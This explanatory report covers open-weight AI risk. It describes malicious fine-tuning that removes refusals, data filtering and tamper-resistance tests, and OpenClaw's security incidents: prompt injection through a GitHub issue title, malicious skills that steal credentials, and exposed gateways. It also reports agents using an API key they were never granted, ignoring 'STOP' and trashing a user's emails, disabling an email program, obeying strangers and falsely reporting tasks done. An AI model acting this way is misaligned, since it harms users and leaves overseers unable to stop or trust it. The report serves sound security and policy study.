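On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in more than five years. The larger of its two versions has about 120 billion parameters. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a near-final copy of this version as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

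OpenAI's staff imagined an attacker who had expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could collect specialised data. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. The staff played the part using the company's own reinforcement learning tools, which were probably better than those most real attackers would have.

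First the team removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on questions and datasets collected by experts, and trained it to search the web while it worked. Early versions lagged furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory procedures, so the team had another OpenAI model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

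They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3). OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold called High, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
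|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on making biological threats | Worse | Too close to separate from all three |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit (average) | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |

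The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's estimate of the human expert score on long written answers, but it still scored below experts at finding errors in procedures. All of these tests measure steps toward making a weapon, mostly through harmless stand-ins, and none shows whether a novice with the model would succeed in a laboratory.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. It improved slightly on unseen professional-level challenges, but the gain was too small to rule out chance, and it stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals did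 not help. Web search provided useful information only 4 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most of the tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It published the weights but did not release the maliciously fine-tuned versions.

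OpenAI did not put the other open models in its comparison through the same hostile training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so the flaw does not undermine the decision to release it. Other developers were slow to copy the method. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

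### Better tools for the same weights

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their test may have understated the worst case. They used a fairly small amount of training data, which included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not put back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also used a simple harness, little more than a web browser and a command line.

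The simplicity of the harness may matter most over time. In the cybersecurity tests, the model failed mainly because it worked poorly as an agent. It misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues tried a few remedies, such as having the model propose several next steps and choose the best, but none added more than four percentage points. They also cite other work in which a harness that tracked progress and passed tasks to subordinate agents improved results. Someone who builds a better harness in 2027 can connect it to the gpt-oss weights from 2025, because OpenAI cannot withdraw them.

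Repeated attempts can also make up for a lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably could not.

They also warned against judging releases by marginal risk alone, because small increases add up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this problem "risk creep". OpenAI's fixed threshold offers some protection, because whether a model reaches High doesn't depend on what rivals have published. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then need new safeguards to keep releasing weights.

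### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data, an attacker who disables its refusals still has to teach it the missing subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered in two stages. A program first searched each document for listed terms that are common in research that might help someone make a biological weapon. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small language model, which classified the content as risky or not. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data.

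The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They scored far lower on the risky biology, and no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the kind of material that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards.

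But a filtered model can still use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, stopped it from using the passages, but nothing the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. They think a model that depends on search gives an attacker limited help, because the attacker could do the searching. The model could still help more if it is better than the attacker at finding and combining information.

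The resistance also looks weaker when measured in dollars instead of steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone who can run 100 can almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filter costs less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the real obstacle. The biology collection they used was part of a set of research materials that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder for an attacker to assemble.

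Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish their weights. The team trained such models with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely intact, and the effect grew with the size of the model. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, and most of the relevant sequences are public. The team concludes that filtering is not enough by itself and that governments or laboratories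 may also have to control access to the data or the models.

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which let them keep more of the useful text around each risky passage. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model could have matched the medical ability of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was only about one 30th. The filtered models were also ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as models treated with a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. Both this paper and Maiwald and colleagues' work suggest that filtering has more effect in larger models, though the models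 in both were far smaller than gpt-oss.

How thoroughly a developer filters training data probably matters a great deal. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found gpt-oss no weaker in biology than they would have expected without the filtering. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

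### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer can also let the model learn everything and then train it so that later fine-tuning has little effect. The best-known attempt, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), tried to lock in both refusals and restrictions on knowledge about weapons. The researchers reported that their method was the first to withstand the attacks they considered, and took this as evidence that the problem was solvable.

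Defences did worse in later tests by other researchers. Casper and colleagues found that, across the field, developers often reported that their defences survived fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when others attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted for several hundred steps. The result depends heavily on the choice of attack, and a developer who tries only a few settings can miss the one that works.

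Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, therefore put 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test. Tampering could push every model's score above 0.74. The method from 2024 lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18 per cent on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended one.

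Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data were harmful and the training was short. In the best case, carefully adjusting the defence cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a business whose own training data contain a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the safeguards. Hossain and colleagues tested defences based on refusal, so their results do not apply to models that never learned the dangerous material.

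*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt any method that works by removing information. It defines resistance by the time an attack takes. Let θ be the released weights and L(θₜ) the model's average error on the attacker's chosen data after t steps of fine-tuning. Resistance is the smallest t at which the expected value of L(θₜ) falls to some target ε or below. A model with no stored knowledge of a subject starts with a large error, but that does not determine how fast the error will fall. A model that learns well may catch up quickly, as the protein models did once they had the missing sequences.

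### Should caution keep open models behind the frontier?

By August 2025, Meta and OpenAI seemed to be settling on the same practice of opening older or weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI launched its more capable GPT-5 as a hosted model two days after gpt-oss. Ben Brooks criticized this practice in a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

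Brooks accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and that it may be impossible to withdraw once a danger is discovered. But the developer is only one of many parties who can prevent harm. Banks can block fraudulent payments, security firms can repair software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check their customers. He argues that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when the evidence makes them confident that it poses a serious risk, and that the evidence on AI did not meet that standard. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 had found that experts disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI, and that it was unclear how AI affected the balance between cyberattackers and defenders.

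Caution also has a drawback, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism". If the best models are available only as paid services, everyone else has to rent essential tools from a few companies and cannot inspect them, adapt them or keep their data private from the provider. People had already published more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Brooks would still let governments require developers to have models tested by outsiders before release, report the results to a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and justify in writing the decision to publish.

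The survey by Casper and colleagues contains many of the arguments an opponent of Brooks would make, though it was not a reply to Brooks. It illustrates why it matters that nobody can undo an open release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, but it could not do the same for gpt-oss, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Some harm from open models was also well documented by then. The survey reports that altered open image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that people had deliberately disabled the safeguards on thousands of open text models.

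These examples show that people misuse open weights, but not that catastrophe is likely, so they only partly answer Brooks. A stronger reply is that open models lag behind closed ones, by 6 to 12 months according to estimates cited by Casper and colleagues. During that time, developers can see how people misuse a new ability while they can still switch it off, and defenders can prepare. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release for the same reason. Brooks would give up much of that time to reduce dependence on a few companies.

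OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was close to what Brooks said he would accept, and the model passed. But it was a fairly easy case because OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with o3, a stronger model that it already ran on its own servers and had judged to be below the High threshold. A company that wanted to publish the most capable model in the world would have no stronger model for comparison, so it would have to rely much more on tests that can miss what an attacker might later achieve.

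## November 2025 to March 2026: OpenClaw and agents with few limits

OpenAI's testers had connected gpt-oss to little more than a web browser and a command line. Three months later, in November 2025, the programmer Peter Steinberger began building a far less restrained harness. He spent an hour on the first version, which linked WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code so that he could text an agent on his computer from his phone. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview published as *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he says he had wanted such an assistant since April, had assumed the big laboratories would make one, and was annoyed that they hadn't.

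On a trip to Marrakesh, Steinberger absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message. He had never built it to handle voice messages, but it answered. By its own account, the agent had found a file with no extension, worked out from the contents that it was audio, and converted it. It had then found a key to OpenAI's paid service on the computer and used that key to have the recording transcribed. Nobody had told the agent that it could use the key. Steinberger describes this as the moment the idea clicked for him.

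In January Steinberger put the agent on a public Discord server, where strangers tried to hack it while he worked. He had not yet built any way to isolate it, so its only protection was an instruction to listen only to him. Enthusiasts made videos about the project, and by the time of the interview more than 180,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was called Clawdbot until Anthropic asked for a new name because this one sounded like Claude. According to the security firm Tenable, it became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 29 January. Within seconds of the first change, scammers took over the account names Steinberger had given up and used one to distribute malware.

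### What OpenClaw connects to a model

OpenClaw runs a program called the gateway on the user's computer. The gateway receives messages from chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, passes them to whichever model the user has chosen, and carries out the tool calls the model returns. Those calls can control a web browser, change files, or run commands in the shell, the text interface through which a program can do almost anything the user can. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes that on a personal machine OpenClaw can by default reach all the local files, credentials and services.

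The agent's personality, instructions and long-term memory are text files, which the gateway adds to the model's input at every turn. The agent can rewrite all of these files. Every 30 minutes the gateway also prompts the agent to go through a checklist, so it can act when nobody has sent it a message. Steinberger's first version of that prompt was "surprise me".

Users extend the agent with skills, which usually combine a script with a plain-language file explaining how to use it. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could upload a skill to ClawHub, the project's public catalogue. The second most downloaded was "Find Skills", which lets an agent look for and add more skills by itself. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) counted more than 56,000 skills on ClawHub by July.

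OpenClaw's code is open, but it can run on either open-weight or closed models. Shapira and colleagues ran four of their agents on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed one. If governments had banned open weights in 2025, OpenClaw would have worked just as well with Claude. Steinberger advised users against small models that run locally because he considered them easy to trick.

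A company that hosts a model can still refuse to serve a particular harness, though this may achieve little. Steinberger set up OpenClaw for a friend who was not a programmer, and the friend soon upgraded to Anthropic's $200 subscription. Anthropic then blocked the friend because its rules did not allow subscriptions to be used this way. The friend signed up with another model developer, MiniMax, for $10 a month and kept using OpenClaw.

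### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta had published a way to judge such agents on 31 October 2025, just before Steinberger built his prototype. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the admission that prompt injection is an unsolved weakness in all language models. Until developers can reliably detect it, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers or pages from the web.
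- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta credits Willison, who in June 2025 described a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison was concerned with stolen data. The third property in Meta's rule also includes the ability to change things, so the rule covers attacks that try to make an agent delete files or spend money.

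Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read the spam (A), access the inbox (B) and send mail (C). Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft but makes the assistant less useful.

| Property removed | What the assistant may still do | What the user gives up |
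|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | Read and answer mail from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone else |
| B, private data | Read untrusted text and send messages in a test environment | Help with the real inbox |
| C, unsupervised action | Read everything and draft replies; send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked | Time spent checking drafts |

None of these remedies depends on the model detecting the attack, but Meta acknowledges that the rule has limits. It does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, or against lesser results of prompt injection such as a false statement in a summary. Users may approve a dangerous action without reading it, and some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, will be hard to fit into the rule. The diagram published with the post was less careful, since it labels any two properties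 together "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

A typical OpenClaw installation has all three properties and does not require approval. Meta's rule also assumes that a new session is a clean start, because the model no longer has the earlier text in its context. OpenClaw's memory files weaken that assumption. They carry over from one session to the next, so an instruction planted by an email could remain in effect in later sessions.

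### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known OpenClaw accident involved no attacker. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had used an agent for weeks to sort a small test inbox. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". On 23 February 2026 she posted screenshots of what followed, which Willison reproduced. The agent announced a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:01 pm Yue wrote "Do not do that", and over the next two minutes she sent "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. Yue wrote that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" because she couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

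News reports differ on how much she lost. Dataconomy reported over 200 emails, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported hundreds, and Gizmodo reported the entire inbox. The posts Willison reproduced don't include a total. The "entire inbox" is probably an exaggeration, since the agent was keeping recent messages and those on the list. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover hers.

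Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. Her instruction to wait was in the earlier part, and the shorter version left it out. OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compaction, but the model has to judge what is important.

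She called it a "rookie mistake". She had searched the agent's instruction files beforehand and deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find. But "confirm before acting" was only a sentence in the model's input, like the emails. If she had given the agent permission to read her mail but not delete it, losing that sentence would have done no damage. Afterwards the agent wrote an apology and added a rule to get explicit approval in future, but this rule was also only text in a file.

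Meta says its Rule of Two does not cover this kind of mistake. If the agent had read mail only from trusted senders, it would have satisfied the rule but could still have emptied the inbox. An approval step enforced by the harness would have prevented both this accident and the theft in Meta's example.

Within days, the project made the agent easier to stop. The release notes for OpenClaw (2026), version 2026.2.24, list new phrases that halt it, including "stop openclaw" in capitals with exclamation marks and the exact words "do not do that". The notes don't mention Yue, but the list includes two of her messages. This is a good fix because the harness detects the phrases itself, so stopping the agent no longer depends on how the model interprets a message.

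Much of the embarrassment fell on Meta, even though OpenClaw was not its product. Fortune (2026) wrote that Yue became the most talked-about person at the company for one day. Krebs on Security (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, said the episode suited Meta's "move fast and break things" style.

### Instructions from strangers

An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, shows how far a prompt injection can spread. Krebs on Security describes the attack, citing an investigation by the security firm grith.ai. Cline's makers used a Claude agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, which anyone could file. On 28 January an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a certain package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get the package into an official Cline update. This put OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers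 whose owners had never asked for it.

The injection worked on a sorting agent built on a hosted model. The attacker chose to install OpenClaw, a convenient choice because it already has everything needed to run commands on someone else's machine.

Shapira and colleagues studied OpenClaw's weaknesses more directly. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had email accounts, Discord access and unrestricted use of the shell. They describe eleven cases, including ones in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, or ran destructive commands. One agent, asked to protect a secret, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not, which is a problem for owners who supervise agents by reading their reports.

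The researchers were looking for failures and did not measure how often they happen. They also report attacks that did not work. In one, an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. The agents showed less initiative than their reputation suggested. Even when told to act autonomously, they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

### Malicious skills

A prompt injection can reach an agent through a malicious skill that the user or the agent installs. In late January the firm Koi Security began checking ClawHub and found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12 per cent. *ASTELD* (2026) reports a wider scan by Bitdefender, which found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or nearly 8 per cent. By 5 February another security team, Antiy CERT, had traced 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publishers, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

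These figures are for listings, and a listed skill does no harm unless someone installs it. Attackers tried to get their skills installed by giving them names similar to popular ones and inflating their ratings and download counts. Some skills showed a fake error message with instructions to fix it by pasting in a command, which installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Others directed the agent to find credentials on the computer and send them out. An attacker needed only a text file and a week-old GitHub account to publish a skill.

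MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration in which a researcher exploited flaws in ClawHub's interface to make a poisoned skill look trustworthy. The skill recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, so a high download count was little evidence that a skill was safe.

Steinberger responded by arranging for VirusTotal, Google's scanning service, to check every skill. He said the scanning would not be perfect but would catch a lot. *ASTELD* gives a less hopeful assessment, because a skill can do harm through ordinary sentences. A scanner can recognise known malicious code, but an instruction to collect the user's keys and send them to a web address for "backup" may look like many legitimate instructions.

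None of this depended on OpenClaw's code being open, since a company with a closed agent could run an equally careless marketplace and an open project could check who its publishers are.

### Servers open to the internet

OpenClaw's users control it through a web page served by the gateway. If that page is reachable from the internet and badly configured, strangers can use it too. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, examined such servers. In a post quoted by Krebs on Security, he wrote that an intruder could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, or alter what the owner saw.

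Counts of reachable installations rose quickly. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found more than 21,000 on 31 January. On 9 February SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the firm SecurityScorecard had found 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries, with 12,812 installations that an attacker could take over by running commands remotely. Three days later Constantinescu (2026) reported more than 135,000 in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The firms did not all count the same thing, so the rise partly reflects wider searching. A server can also be reachable without anyone having broken into it.

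Sources disagree about whether users or the software were to blame. Techzine reports that OpenClaw automatically accepted connections from every network, including the public internet. Censys says that OpenClaw is designed to run locally. Steinberger says the page was meant for local use and that his documentation was "screaming" at people not to expose it. He later accepted that a dangerous setting counts as a vulnerability if the software permits it.

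Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity warned about critical flaws in OpenClaw and stressed how much of the computer it could access. SecurityScorecard thought the public was worrying about the wrong thing. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says the immediate risk was "not autonomy, but access". Most of the evidence from that winter supports this, although what happened to Yue's inbox is an exception.

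### Steinberger's replies

Steinberger thinks critics made OpenClaw look worse than it is, partly by testing agents with unusual privileges. In *State of the Claw*, a talk he gave when the project was about five months old, he said that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner, that an agent in a group chat should be isolated from the rest of the computer, and that researchers should disclose any settings they had loosened. Shapira and colleagues went against his advice by putting agents in group chats with people who were not their owners and by leaving the agents' tools unrestricted. They did disclose this, and they ran each agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which is safer than what many ordinary users did. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, thought that many people were starting OpenClaw on their laptops with no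 isolation.

OpenClaw lets users run it in isolation, restrict it to a list of permitted actions and check the installation for common mistakes with a single command. Steinberger argues that a properly configured OpenClaw is not very different from OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents with their approval steps switched off, and he says every engineer he knows runs them that way. That is a fair point about the larger companies, but engineers understand the risk better than the beginners who arrived on OpenClaw's Discord server asking what a terminal was. Steinberger told them they shouldn't use it yet, and they installed it anyway. OpenClaw's safety depends on its users configuring it carefully, and by February he no longer had any control over who those users were.

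*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that companies often model their own agents on open projects like OpenClaw, or copy the code. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports attacks on OpenClaw and five such products. Attempts to steal credentials never succeeded against OpenClaw, but succeeded 86 per cent of the time against one variant, QClaw. Attempts to gain initial access succeeded 18 per cent of the time against OpenClaw, 64 per cent against AutoClaw and never against MaxClaw. The percentages suggest that each category contained only about a dozen attacks, so small differences mean little, but the large ones suggest that how a company packages an agent greatly affects its security.

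Steinberger also argues that stronger models resist prompt injection better. He says that when people tried to trick his public Discord bot into revealing its personality file, the bot laughed at them. Newer models plausibly catch crude attempts, since developers train them to, but one bot that strangers attacked for fun is weak evidence. He concedes that injection remains unsolved and that an attacker with unlimited tries may get through. He also agreed with Fridman's suggestion that a smarter model might be harder to deceive but able to do more damage once deceived. A stronger model would also do little to stop a skill that steals passwords by running its own code.

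### What outsiders found and fixed

Because the code was public, many security researchers were able to examine it, and did. In his talk, Steinberger said the project had received 1,142 security reports, about 17 a day, with 99 marked critical, and had closed about 60 per cent. Many reports seemed to come from AI agents, and few included a useful fix, so a small group of volunteers had to check them all. Early on, one researcher sent a fix with his report, and Steinberger more or less hired him. Later, companies, particularly the chipmaker Nvidia, lent engineers.

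In late January, researchers at the firm DepthFirst made one of these discoveries, which probably spared many people trouble. They found that a malicious web page could steal the key to a user's gateway. According to GitLab's advisory, when the user clicked a link, their own browser sent the key to the attacker, who could then connect, switch off the agent's restrictions and run commands. The attack worked even on installations that accepted only local connections, so people who had followed Steinberger's advice were vulnerable too. The project released a fix before the flaw became public on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

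Meta's 2024 argument for outside scrutiny applies better to a harness than to weights, because programmers could find the faulty lines in OpenClaw and fix them completely. But users still have to install the fix, and Techzine reports that most of the exposed installations were running older versions.

### Moltbook and the job offers

In late January the developer Matt Schlicht had an OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a discussion site on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Schlicht said he had not written a line of its code. According to Krebs on Security, the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. Agents on the site founded a religion around a giant lobster, and people widely shared screenshots of others apparently plotting against humanity. Some people begged Steinberger to shut down the site, which he did not own.

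The number of agents is less impressive than it sounds, because they had posted only a little over 100,000 messages, about one for every fifteen agents. Steinberger called the site "the finest slop" and pointed out that nobody could tell whether an agent had written a post on its own or a person had told it to write something frightening. He also thought the site was completely insecure, but doubted that this mattered, since nothing on it was private. Fridman replied that agents could leak the keys to their owners' accounts.

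Meta bought Moltbook in March, having already tried to recruit Steinberger. In the interview he says that Meta and OpenAI were the most interesting of the companies courting him, and that Zuckerberg had spent a week using OpenClaw and sending him comments on what was great and what was terrible. OpenAI tried to attract him with very fast computing. He told both companies that the project had to stay open source. In February, OpenAI hired him to work on personal agents.

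OpenClaw was to move to an independent foundation. Steinberger recruited maintainers from several companies so that OpenAI would not appear to control the project. The arrangement gave OpenAI the creator of the world's most popular permissive agent without putting OpenAI's name on it. When asked why a project run largely by one person had beaten so many well-funded companies, Steinberger said they all took themselves too seriously.

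## Early 2026: Does fear for the brand make companies safer?

At a gathering in Tokyo on 30 March 2026, Steinberger told AFP that OpenClaw "couldn't have come from those big companies". He said they "would have worried too much about what could go wrong" (Forster, *AI agent future is coming, OpenClaw creator tells AFP*). A few weeks earlier, Steinberger had said only that they took themselves too seriously.

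His claim implies that a company with a valuable name releases later and restricts more because it has more to lose when its product goes wrong. Someone with little to lose releases first and shows people what is possible. The large companies then follow, because their customers would otherwise leave. On this view, fear for the brand makes a careful company's own products safer, but it may only delay riskier products until someone else releases them.

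OpenClaw fits the argument fairly well. Large companies already sold coding agents that engineers could run without approvals, but none sold a personal assistant with similar freedom, which annoyed Steinberger. He made one, OpenClaw, and afterwards OpenAI hired him and Meta bought Moltbook.

But Steinberger took some care even though he had no corporate brand to protect. He told AFP that he worried about misuse and had deliberately kept OpenClaw awkward to install so that people would stop and read about prompt injection first. A "cottage industry" of companies then charged people to make installation easier, weakening this safeguard.

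### Expected brand loss, with invented numbers

A simple formula helps to show when fear for the brand should work:

**Expected brand loss = chance of harm × chance that people blame the firm × size of the firm's loss if they do**

The public's expected loss is the chance of harm multiplied by the damage to the public. The firm and the public therefore both gain when harm becomes less likely, but they may value that gain very differently. The figures below are invented. The chances are for one year, and the firm in the last row is worth $100 billion.

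| Invented case | Chance of harm | Chance of blame | Firm's loss if blamed | Expected brand loss | Damage to the public | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branded agent leaks customers' mail | 2% | 90% | $1 billion | $18 million | $300 million | $6 million |
| Stranger commits fraud with downloaded weights | 2% | 5% | $1 billion | $1 million | $300 million | $6 million |
| Catastrophe larger than the firm | 0.1% | 100% | $100 billion | $100 million | $2 trillion | $2 billion |

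Suppose a safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve the chance of harm in either of the first two cases, which differ only in how likely the firm is to be blamed. The firm with the branded agent will buy it, because it cuts the expected brand loss by $9 million, but the firm that published weights will not, because it would save only $500,000. The public would gain $3 million in both cases.

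Fear for the brand can also make a company too cautious. If the safeguard cost $5 million, the firm with the branded agent would still buy it, although the public would gain only $3 million. Customers would probably bear some of that cost through higher prices, or get a less useful agent.

In the third case, everyone blames the firm and it loses everything, but it still has too little reason to prevent the harm. A $200 million safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $1 billion in expected losses but the firm only $50 million. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so once a disaster is bad enough to wipe it out, its owners have no further financial reason to fear a worse one. The formula leaves out any concern they may have for the victims.

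The formula can also describe the race. A lone programmer who faces the same chances as the firm with the branded agent, but would lose only $100,000 from a scandal, has an expected loss of $1,800, so he releases his product. Suppose the large firm had expected to earn $10 million from a similar product and held back because the expected brand loss was $18 million. If holding back now means losing another $20 million in business to the newcomer, releasing is worth $30 million, which exceeds the expected brand loss, so the firm releases the product even though it is as dangerous as before.

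### Google waits, then hurries

Google is the best-documented case. It already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Employees soon asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI work, answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" in giving wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explains the worry that people who had seen a Google chatbot state falsehoods might trust the company's search results less. Google had let the public try LaMDA in August 2022, but only in structured scenarios.

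Google's co-founder Sergey Brin later described the company's caution as a mistake, which is useful evidence because executives often call their reasons for delay "safety". In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he says Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He also says Google had underinvested in the technology and not taken it seriously enough, so fear was only part of the explanation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has given a milder account, quoted by NDTV, that the chatbot still had many problems and Google would probably have released it a few months later anyway.

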